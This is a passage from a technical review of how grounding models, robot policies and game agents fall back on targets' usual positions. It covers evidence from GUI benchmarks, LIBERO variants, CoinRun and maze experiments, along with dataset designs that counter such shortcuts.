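On the original pages, the models found 87 to 93 percent of the targets named in the instructions, so the evidence was clear enough to use. A model that clicked where a button usually appears should lose much of its accuracy when the buttons change places. But the losses were small, and only one of twelve comparisons was statistically significant. Individual answers were less stable than the averages, with 378 clicks going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. If the models had relied on old positions, most of the changes should have been from right to wrong.

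Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the results on smaller pages that the models had memorised absolute positions. They observed clicks on elements that stood where the target had been at full size, but they don't report how many. Some clicks like this will happen by chance, because a wrong click often lands on some element. Shrinking the page also cuts the area of every target by about half, which makes targets harder to hit. The shuffled pages test position better because they move buttons without shrinking the whole page, and the results on them show little sign of a shortcut.

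### Small targets and similar elements

Other researchers explain misclicks without appealing to typical positions. In *BAMI*, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors by TianXi-Action-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each error, they hid random parts of the screenshot 300 times and mapped where the model clicked. They attributed 27 errors to confusion with similar or misleading elements, 10 to a small offset from the right element, and 7 to a failure to recognise the target. The other six fitted none of these categories.

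Their remedy is to have the model make a rough prediction and then predict again from an enlarged crop around it, while a second model chooses among several candidates at each step. Accuracy rose from 51.9 to 57.8 percent. Changing the output format can also help. *Seg2Click* (2026) trains a model to mark the clickable area of the screen instead of writing coordinates as text, and this was more accurate on all three benchmarks in matched comparisons. Writing coordinates as text therefore seems to cause some additional misses.

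*BAMI* traces the confusion between elements to the text loss, which treats 189 as nearly correct when the answer is 789. But an error in one digit would put the click at a more or less arbitrary spot. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, checked where wrong clicks land, using ten models and five datasets. In the median model, 74 to 89 percent of wrong clicks hit another element, depending on the dataset, compared with 23 to 39 percent of random clicks on the same screens. One-digit errors can't explain most of these wrong clicks, and neither can a number that a model overuses, such as 1024, unless it falls on an element far more often than a random click does.

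Different models also tended to choose the same wrong element. In 55 to 79 percent of the tasks that at least two models failed, more than one model clicked the same wrong element. *ConClick* used 4,292 training examples that teach a model to prefer the target to a wrong element that another model had chosen. Training on these examples and an equal number of ordinary ones raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.7 to 66.0 percent.

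Most misclicks by these models are therefore failures of identification, but position may still play a role. A model that can't distinguish between two similar buttons may pick the one in the more usual place, much like the earlier rule of choosing the mug nearest the middle. *BAMI* would count that as confusion between similar elements, and *ConClick* as a click on a wrong element. Several models might click the same wrong button because its label resembles the instruction, or because they learned the same layouts from similar training data. Swapping the two buttons would show which explanation is right, since a model misled by the label would still click the wrong button in its new place.

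## Do robots and game agents go to where the target usually is?

When someone asks a robot for the red mug, its network, called a policy, outputs arm movements instead of coordinates. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as π(a | v, ℓ), the probability of an action a given the camera's view v and the instruction ℓ. The formula doesn't include the mug's position, but the gripper has to reach the mug to pick it up, so the policy must locate it implicitly. The place where the gripper first closes shows where the policy located the mug.

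A benchmark with a fixed layout lets the policy skip this step. Suppose the mug's position varies uniformly by up to 1 centimetre either way along each axis of the table. The position spread V is then 0.67 square centimetres, so an arm that always reaches for the average position typically misses by about 0.8 centimetres, which a gripper may well tolerate. The best constant guess, which was a poor compromise between distant positions in the earlier examples, is nearly right every time here, so training does little to teach the policy to locate the mug.

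### What happens when the objects move

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its test tasks have the same objects, instructions and scenery as its training tasks, with only slight differences in starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences as too small to see. It introduces a harder version that can change the look of the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings.

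The tests covered three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which are vision-language models extended to output movements. Such models succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the original tasks. With the objects in new positions, success fell to zero or nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38 percent of the time on LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's four task suites, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

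Zhou and colleagues also moved objects progressively farther from their original positions. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4. The arm usually headed for the object's old position. In one example, the salad dressing was missing from the scene, but the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. In another, a tin of alphabet soup was in that place, and the arm picked it up. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the arm's movements. These examples don't show how often each failure occurs.

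### Why LIBERO-Plus shows smaller drops

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also changed the layout of LIBERO scenes, and the models did much better. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1 to 77.1 percent, and π0 from 94.2 to 70.4. Two of the ten models they tested, OpenVLA and UniVLA, dropped to 32 and 34 percent.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on both benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three suites for LIBERO-PRO.

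| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, new layout | LIBERO-PRO, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 72.6 | 9.4 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 73.2 | 5.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 74.3 | 11.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 7.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 85.8 | 31.7 |

Part of the difference comes from how each benchmark changes the layout. LIBERO-Plus adds distracting objects, moves the target, or both, so the target stays in its usual place in some scenes. When Fei and colleagues tested the two changes separately, adding distractors barely affected five of the models, including π0, while moving the target lowered success considerably. LIBERO-PRO's layout test always moves the target, by swapping it with another object.

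Distance also matters. Zhang and colleagues moved each of three objects in LIBERO-Goal to six new positions and left its old place empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the requested object.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

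The three π models can therefore correct for a small shift, and they will score high on a benchmark with many small shifts. OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever found a moved object in this test, even a nearby one. Its 72.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus probably comes mostly from scenes where the target had barely moved or had not moved at all.

A robot can fail a task for reasons other than reaching for the target's old position. On LIBERO-Spatial, the six models first closed the gripper on the right object in 71 to 90 percent of attempts with new positions, but completed only 0 to 45 percent of the tasks. Many attempts therefore failed later, perhaps on the way to the destination. Models also fail when the target hasn't moved. In tests by Fei and colleagues, π0's success rate fell to 6.6 percent when the arm started from a different pose. Success rates alone therefore overstate how much of the problem is a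 positional shortcut, and the place where the gripper closes is better evidence.

### Why the arm doesn't go to the middle

A coordinate network that can't tell which of two mugs is the target lowers its squared error by predicting the midpoint between them. The robot policies instead mostly went to a specific location from training. They learn by imitation, so their loss compares their movements with recorded demonstrations, and their outputs can represent several alternatives.

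Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, analyse the loss of π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. Both use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of movements in small steps. Let a₀ be the random start, a the demonstrated movements, and t the progress from 0 to 1. Training mixes the two:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta

The network receives this mixture, the view s and the instruction ℓ, and must predict the direction from a₀ to a. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean:

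v* = average of (a − a₀), given aₜ, t, s and ℓ

The predicted direction is an average, but it depends on the mixture so far. Suppose half the demonstrations end at a mug 20 centimetres from the left and half at one 80 centimetres from the left. The first step heads towards the average, 50. As the process continues, the mixture fits one mug better than the other, and the predicted direction increasingly leads to that mug. The finished movement ends at 20 or 80, so using squared error to train the steps doesn't make the movement end at the midpoint. A policy trained with a distance loss to output a single movement could still average two alternatives.

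Chen and colleagues point out that each instruction in LIBERO comes with a narrow range of movements, which leaves a policy few alternatives to average. Given the instruction, the object's position in the image adds almost nothing to the policy's prediction. A policy that locates the object can therefore have nearly the same loss as one that has memorised a movement for each instruction.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't separate the target from its usual position. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations to all of them, the success rate with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks.

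### Which familiar place does the arm choose?

An arm that returns to the old place might be relying on the scene or on the instruction. Swapping the objects can't show which, because both would lead the arm to the same place. Zhang and colleagues therefore also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, choosing scenes where that object was not where it had been in its own training task. A policy that relies on the scene should go where it was trained to go in that scene. A policy that recalls a place for each instruction should go where the requested object was in that object's training task. Only a policy that finds the object should go to where it is now.

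OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved the arm according to the scene, and the new request hardly affected where it went. Similarly, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object was largely unchanged when they gave it a blank instruction. In most LIBERO suites, the layout of the scene is enough to identify the task, so a policy doesn't need the instruction.

Xu and colleagues suggest a general reason why policies learn to rely on the picture. The training data vary far more in images than in instructions, because a demonstration with 200 frames provides 200 different pairs of view and action but only one instruction.

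That can't be the whole explanation, because the three π models responded to the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST, and π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had been in training. This is the rule described earlier, in which each request has one fixed position. A test that changes only the instruction can't detect it.

### Replaying a movement or correcting it

Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions, and compared the arm's behaviour with the requested task and with the tasks in the demonstrations. In 69 percent of the trials, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task (52 percent of all trials), sometimes another task from training (15 percent), and occasionally a mixture. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27 percent of trials, and moved without a coherent plan in 4 percent.

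These shares depend on the changes that Chen and colleagues chose. In two kinds of trial, a familiar behaviour could still be correct. Excluding those trials raises the share of familiar behaviour to 87 percent of 291 trials. A second person labelled 117 of the trials, and the chance-corrected agreement on whether the behaviour was familiar was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. GR00T-N1.7 showed familiar behaviour in 73 percent of the same 381 trials.

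π0.5 used the camera to adjust its grasp even after choosing the wrong place to grasp, so it was not simply repeating stored coordinates. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped it with another object, the arm often went to the target's old place and picked up the wrong object. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one that now stood in the target's old place. In all nine of these trials, the arm followed that wrong object to its shifted position.

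The 10-centimetre result agrees with the distance table, in which π0.5 reached every target moved by less than 20 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues found that the part of π0.5 that produces movements attends strongly to an object when the gripper is close to it, and less as the distance grows. This may explain the limit, because the arm could already be near the wrong object by the time visual feedback has a strong influence.

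Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5's internal state determines which task it attempts. They kept the scene and instruction the same but replaced the state that the movement-producing part of the policy reads with one computed from another task's first picture and instruction. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The replacement removed the current camera view from the state, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the picture.

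### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

The failure could start earlier, if the policy can't find the named object. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the word for an object attends to each part of the picture. When a wine bottle moves, PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which the three π models started, shifts this attention to the bottle's new position. π0.5 does too, and its share of attention on the moved bottle rose from 0 to 30 percent. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not shift to the new position. The models differed in this way before they trained on LIBERO, so their earlier robot training probably caused the difference.

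Attention shows only that information about the object is available, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. On one route, the words influence how the model processes the picture, and the part that produces movement reads the result. On the other, that part reads the words directly. In 200 attempts with swapped objects, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved target 29 times by a strict count. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old place.

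π0.5 therefore does use the picture to find the requested object, but its memory of the usual place often wins. With objects in their original positions, blocking the direct route still left 199 successful reaches in 200, so the conflict would not show up in an ordinary test. For π0, neither block produced a single reach to a moved target, which fits the finding that its attention did not follow moved objects. The same visible error can thus come from a model that can't find the object and from one that finds it and goes elsewhere.

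Zhang and colleagues turned these blocks into a correction that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, they compute the normal direction v and measure how much blocking each route changes it. They call the contribution of the route through the picture v_g and that of the direct route v_d. The corrected direction is

v + 5v_g − v_d

This raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 first gripped the moved target on LIBERO-Object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the evaluation's starting states, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

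Strengthening the whole instruction can make things worse. With an earlier method that does this, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup only 5 times in 50, down from 21. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Separating the routes doesn't help with every object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the model's attention was little stronger on the right object than on others, and the correction did not improve its reaching.

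### Training with the same words and different places

Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but requires a different movement. For LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted the scene, transformed the arm's path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the successful attempts. Each training update adds the ordinary imitation losses for both demonstrations in a pair, so the network can't fit both by learning a single movement per instruction.

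The method raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36 to 59 percent, using the same number of updates and examples per update. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. On LIBERO-Spatial, for example, success was 52.7 percent with ordinary training, 72.1 percent with the new demonstrations in random order, and 74.4 percent with pairs.

It must also be possible to tell from the picture which movement is right. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the most visible landmarks in similar parts of the picture, and the success rate on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. Mirroring left to right or adding a shift avoided the problem.

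The same comparison on a real robot arm used 400 demonstrations for each policy. One policy was trained on a single layout, and the other two on four layouts that required different reaches for the same instruction. At positions that appeared in none of the layouts, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Using four layouts raised this to 30, and pairing the demonstrations raised it to 35. At familiar positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 attempts and the other two in 37 each.

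The policies learned to distinguish only what varied in training. When the instruction named a new destination for a bowl, ordinary π0.5 put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 attempts, and the retrained model did so in 3. But when the instruction named a different object, both models still picked up the bowl, because every LIBERO-Spatial instruction in training involved a bowl.

### The coin at the end of the level

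Several years earlier, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had described a similar failure in game agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds, to train an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent started at the left, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

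When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from the far end of the level, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Like a hit rate, the reward depends on whether the agent reaches the coin and not on how close it gets, so it doesn't favour the centre. The best fixed answer is the coin's most common position, which in this game was the far end.

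However, the part of the network that chose the agent's movements had learned to go right rather than to go to the coin's usual position. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 attempts that reached the wall. A separate part of the network, which estimates future reward during training, had learned the usual position, since its estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be.

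An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent earned nearly as much reward as with a visible one, so most of its successes were accidental. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, compared a trained agent with one that randomly alternated between running right and jumping right. The trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, a difference the paper attributes to avoiding monsters and lava. In one attempt, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

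### How much variation is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent missed it far less often in the test. Placing it at random in more levels helped further.

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share. They spread the coins evenly over the last part of every training level, at intervals of a tenth of the level's length, and averaged the results over ten training runs. When the coins covered the last 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. That range contains only three positions, two of them before the end, so an agent that only ran right would often have missed the reward.

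Agents in mazes needed much more variation during training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse agent had to find cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, from 1 by 1 up to 16 by 16 cells. Larger regions led to better results, but the agents kept using the location until the region was quite large. In the largest mazes (25 by 25 cells), a 16 by 16 region covers 41 percent of the area.

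The difference between the two games may come from what the agent sees. The view in CoinRun moves with the agent, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like a coin anywhere else. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, and the corner is easy to recognise. Going to the corner first and then looking for cheese nearby also works well as long as the region where the cheese appears is small.

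*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze, in which the cheese is placed at random with an adjustable probability and otherwise in a corner. It proposes selecting training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training would use those levels more often.

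### An agent that pursued both cheese and corner

Later researchers studied the agent that had trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region. TurnTrout notes in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that the agent started in the bottom left corner and reliably reached the cheese in training. Running to the same corner cell every time would not have been enough, because the cheese could be in any free cell of the region. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. The region covered the whole maze in the smallest ones, so the agent had some practice with cheese in every direction.

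In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. They chose mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

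The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner or farther from the fork, whether measured in a straight line or along the path. A formula using these three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that plans the shortest route, because the agent can't walk through walls. The effect of this distance suggests that the agent responded to cheese that looked close.

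Mini and colleagues also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's position. Setting a single value in one of these channels to a high number often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The network had therefore learned to locate the cheese, but its tendency to head for the usual region still influenced whether the mouse went to the cheese.

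The same analysis covered agents trained with other region sizes. Agents trained with a region of 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 cells did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 area. Agents trained with a region of 3 by 3 cells or larger did, but all of them, even with a region of 15 by 15 cells, were less likely to pursue cheese that was further from the corner.

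## How can a dataset be built so that guessing does not pay?

In the hedging model, the best constant guess has an average squared error of V. A network that picks the right object with probability p can lower this to V(1 − p²), a gain of Vp². Dataset builders can't set p, but their placement of the targets determines V.

### What an even spread changes

If the red mug always stands near the middle of a unit square, with V = 0.02, a network that picks the right object half the time has a loss 0.005 lower than the constant guess. If the mug is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, V is 0.167 and the difference is 0.042, more than eight times as large. The constant guess is also within 0.1 of the mug only 3 percent of the time with the even spread, compared with 39 percent for the tight cluster if it is shaped like a bell curve and the guess is at its centre.

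As a share of the loss, however, the gain is 25 percent in both cases. The larger absolute gain matters most when position error is only part of the loss, alongside a term for box size or a fixed amount of error from careless labels. Many optimisers also rescale their steps to adjust for the size of the gradient, so a network that learns only positions may benefit less than the eightfold figure suggests.

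Hedging still lowers the loss when the spread is even, because the best blend lies a fraction p of the way from the centre to the chosen object, whatever the value of V.

### Trackers that learned to answer "the centre"

A tracker receives a small picture of an object from the start of a video and has to find the same object in a larger crop from a later frame. If the target is in the exact centre of every training crop, V is zero and the tracker gains nothing by comparing the two pictures.

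Earlier trackers could train on such crops safely because they used shallow networks without padding, whose response moves with the target. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *SiamRPN++*, wanted to use ResNet-50, a much deeper network that needs padding, but suspected that padding would let it learn a spatial bias. They trained a padded network three times, once with the targets exactly in the centre, once with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, and once with random shifts of up to 32. They added up the heatmaps from each version over a test set. Without shifts, the probability near the border fell to zero, whatever the target looked like. With larger shifts the heatmaps became flatter, and at 32 pixels they more closely matched the locations of the test targets.

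The shifts had a large effect on tracking. On VOT2018, a set of 60 test videos, the tracker trained without them had an expected average overlap of only 0.14. This score rises when the predicted boxes fit the target well and falls when the tracker loses it. Li and colleagues' finished tracker scored 0.414, but it also combined features from several layers, so the shifts don't explain the whole difference. Still, every ResNet-50 version in their comparison of designs scored at least 0.320. They call a suitable shift, up to 64 pixels in each direction, vital for training a deep tracker of this kind.

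The larger crop is 255 pixels wide, so shifts of up to 64 pixels spread the targets over the middle half of its width and height. With the crop scaled to a unit square, V is 0.042, a quarter of its value for an even spread. Some preference for the middle is also reasonable in tracking, because an object seldom moves far between two frames.

Shifting a crop moves everything in it together. The same is true of the shifted photographs that Szabó and Horváth used to retrain their networks. If the requested mug is always the middle one of three, it is still the middle one after any shift. Breaking that pattern requires moving the objects independently, which is easiest in a simulator.

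### Moving every object in a simulator

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, trained a small vision-language model to control a robot arm by writing programs, which often need the pixel coordinates of an object. In an early version of the training data, each object's position had a standard deviation of about 1.4 centimetres. When the researchers replaced the picture with another, the probability the model gave to its coordinates didn't change. The model had learned a position for each task and was ignoring the picture.

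Fan and colleagues then collected demonstrations in which positions had a standard deviation of about 15 centimetres, which multiplies V by about 115. Bits are a better measure of the incentive than V here, because this model writes coordinates as text and trains with cross-entropy. For bell-shaped distributions, the wider spread adds about 6.8 bits to what the picture can reveal about each position. Fan and colleagues report that the model then read positions from the current picture. But they also mixed in more tasks and varied the lighting and camera, and they give no matching figure for the picture test on the new data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the spread.

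The model could also copy coordinates from its earlier answers in the same episode instead of looking again. To discourage this, the researchers hid earlier coordinates during training with 20 percent probability.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) rebuilt the LIBERO demonstrations on a larger scale. LIBERO has 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks. Their program cuts a demonstration into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and records the gripper's path relative to the object that each phase involves. It then moves the objects and furniture, applies the same relative paths at the new positions, and joins the phases with new movements. A simulator replays the result, and the program keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations. In about 70 percent of attempts, objects could go anywhere within the arm's reach, and the rest used smaller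 displacements.

The policy's input also changed to include a list of objects and their positions. A separate network, trained on the simulator's labels, produces this list from the camera picture. It finds more than 99 percent of the objects, with a typical position error of about 3 millimetres. The part of the policy that produces movements takes this list as input, along with compressed versions of the camera views and the instruction.

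The table compares the smaller of two RageVLA versions with π0.5, the strongest earlier model on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard. It gives the percentage of tasks completed after two kinds of change.

| Suite | New positions, π0.5 | New positions, RageVLA | New appearance, π0.5 | New appearance, RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 38 | 36 | 97 | 72 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 20 | 53 | 97 | 92 |
| LIBERO-10 | 8 | 51 | 92 | 45 |
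| LIBERO-Object | 17 | 94 | 98 | 78 |

Across all five kinds of change in the benchmark, RageVLA averaged 72 percent and π0.5 averaged 53 percent. RageVLA did worse when objects looked different, and its training data never varied their colours or textures. It lost little performance on the original tasks, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time.

RageVLA succeeded 52 percent of the time when the instruction named a new task, compared with 1 percent for π0.5 on the leaderboard. The gap is partly due to the usual test programs, which read the instruction from a file name that still describes the old task and then check whether the robot has done the new one. In a separate test with the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 26 percent.

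Singh and Kanjilal also measured how far an object can move before the policies fail. When they moved the target 28 centimetres along one axis of the table in LIBERO-Object, RageVLA still succeeded 86.5 percent of the time and π0.5 10.5 percent. Moving it the same distance along the other axis reduced RageVLA's success rate to 49.5 percent. One task in ten was impossible in that test because the basket had been moved off the table in the files, but that explains only a small part of the drop.

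### Does the policy use the positions it receives?

A policy trained on many layouts could have memorised many movements. To test this, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list the position of the next one and left the camera pictures unchanged. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent in the original LIBERO layouts, where a memorised movement would work best, and from 96.5 to 3 percent in layouts with swapped objects. The policy's movements therefore depend heavily on the positions in the list.

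Another result suggests that the policy still relies somewhat on the objects' usual positions. Without the list, it still succeeded 96.5 percent of the time in the original layouts, but only 69 percent in the swapped ones. The list was missing in both cases, so the familiar layout apparently helped. This reliance may come from the smaller displacements in the training data, which leave the objects concentrated around their original places.

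These tests also don't show whether the new data or the object list produced the better results. The list labels each object with its category, which largely solves identification before the policy acts. Singh and Kanjilal acknowledge that they didn't measure the two effects separately, and that π0.5 had been trained only on the original demonstrations.

Systems that write code avoid LIBERO's fixed movements in another way, by calling a separate tool to find the object and then calculating where to move. Fan and colleagues report 78.5 percent on LIBERO-PRO for their small model, and cite 94 percent for GPT-6 Astra working this way.

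### A wide spread can stop a policy from learning

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) varied how widely objects were spread while keeping the task the same. A simulated arm had to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. Each object had its own region of the table, which the researchers enlarged in steps until every object could be anywhere. They trained a SmolVLA policy at each step.

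The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the policy grasped the right object and the percentage in which the gripper ended within 5 centimetres of it. The last column is a calculation for a blind policy that always goes to the centre of the requested object's region. It assumes even placement across the region and ignores height.

| Where each object can be | Right object grasped | Within 5 cm | Blind policy within 5 cm |
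|---|---|---|---|
| Region of 4 by 6 cm | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Region of 8 by 12 cm | 37 | 93 | 73 |
| Region of 12 by 16 cm | 41 | 100 | 41 |
| Anywhere on 35 by 50 cm | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With the smallest regions, a gripper that ends near the right object is not evidence that the policy used the picture. With regions of 12 by 16 centimetres, SmolVLA did much better than the blind policy, so it was using the picture to find whatever was in the expected region. When the objects could be anywhere, it did no better than a gripper that always goes to the middle of the table.

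Reaching for an object that could be anywhere on the table was hard even when it was the only one there. The gripper ended near it in 38 percent of attempts. With two objects, a policy that located each one just as well and chose between them at random should have ended near the correct one in about 19 percent of attempts, but SmolVLA did so in 4 percent. This result resembles the training plateau described earlier.

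Emukpere and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000, and SmolVLA's success rate went from 2 to 1 percent. They conclude that more data alone isn't enough. But 100,000 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds contain 5 million time steps, while their default training run processes 3.84 million examples. If the larger run used the default length, it ended before the policy had seen all its data once. RageVLA's policy processed about 64 million examples and also received the object list. Either difference could explain why RageVLA's policy learned from widely spread objects and SmolVLA did not.

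### Two instructions for one picture

Builders can also make a blind guess fail without moving anything, by asking for two different objects in the same picture. Suppose the red mug is at position a, the blue mug is at position b, and they are a distance d apart. A predictor that ignores the words must give the same answer g to both requests. By the same algebra that gave the best constant guess,

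average squared error = |g − midpoint|² + d²/4

The error is therefore at least d²/4, however well the predictor knows the usual positions. If the mugs are half the picture's width apart, this minimum is 0.0625. When objects are placed uniformly at random and independently in the unit square, it averages 0.083, as calculated earlier for the midpoint of two mugs. Dataset builders can raise the minimum by choosing pairs that are far apart.

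Under all-or-nothing scoring, a pair counts only if both answers are right. A predictor that ignores the words and gives the same point for both requests scores zero, unless the mugs are so close that the point is within the tolerance of both. Choosing a mug at random for each request passes a quarter of the pairs on average. *GUI-Primitives* builds its screenshot test from such pairs.

Training on paired instructions can still favour hedging, where the network predicts a point between the two mugs. If the network assigns a well-calibrated probability p to one mug being the target, its lowest expected squared error is p(1 − p)d², where d is the distance between the mugs. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers this error only from 0.25d² to 0.24d², so early progress in telling the mugs apart barely reduces the loss.

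In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies on LIBERO without giving them instructions. In the three suites where the scene is usually enough to identify the task, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 83 to 98 percent of the tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten different tasks, it completed 10 percent and π0.5 completed 10.2 percent. A policy that always performed the same task would also score 10 percent.

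They then wrote new, feasible instructions for the familiar LIBERO scenes. The gripper of π0.5 touched the newly requested object in 30.8 percent of attempts, but the original task's object in 65.6 percent. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7 and 83.6 percent. In one suite, removing the original task's object raised the average success rate of three policies from 20 to 40 percent.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds more instructions to robot recordings that have only one. A vision-language model takes a moment in the recording and generates a description of something else the robot could have done, such as turning towards a door, together with a simple command such as "turn left". A small policy that follows only simple commands then generates the movement for that command. The resulting training set contains several instructions for the same view, each with its own movement.

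Their argument for this uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction reveals about the movement once the picture is known. If each picture has one possible movement, the instruction adds no information, and a network can ignore it without predicting any worse. With two equally likely movements, an instruction that determines the right one adds 1 bit, and with ten it adds 3.3 bits. Glossop and colleagues report a 27 percent improvement both in navigation and in picking up objects among distractors. They probably mean percentage points, since they also say the method doubled the success rate in navigation.

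### The objects have to change places too

If the red mug is always on the left and the blue one always on the right, paired instructions won't reveal that a network has learned one place per request. LIBERO-Goal has this weakness. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.9 percent of LIBERO-Goal's tasks and needs the instruction to do so, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues it almost never reached an object that had been moved.

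Adding a second picture with the mugs swapped does reveal it. Pairing each picture with each request gives a block of four cases. The table shows how several rules perform on one picture and on the whole block.

| Rule | Average squared error, one picture | Both right | Average squared error, whole block | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the mugs | d²/4 | 0% | d²/4 | 0% |
| One place per request, correct for the original picture | 0 | 100% | d²/2 | 0% |
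| A random mug each time | d²/2 | 25% | d²/2 | 6% |
| The requested mug | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A network also fails on this block if it processes the picture and the words separately, computing a position from each and adding the two. Swapping the words then shifts its answer by the same amount and in the same direction in both pictures, whereas the correct answers shift in opposite directions. The best it can do is predict the midpoint in all four cases, so its average squared error is again at least d²/4.

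Robotics researchers have built versions of this. Chen and colleagues' paired demonstrations keep the instruction and change the layout, so a policy has to use the image, just as *CAST* makes it use the instruction. *APT* (2026), a paper on training robot policies to follow instructions, randomises the layout, camera viewpoint and instruction together in its test, even for familiar objects.

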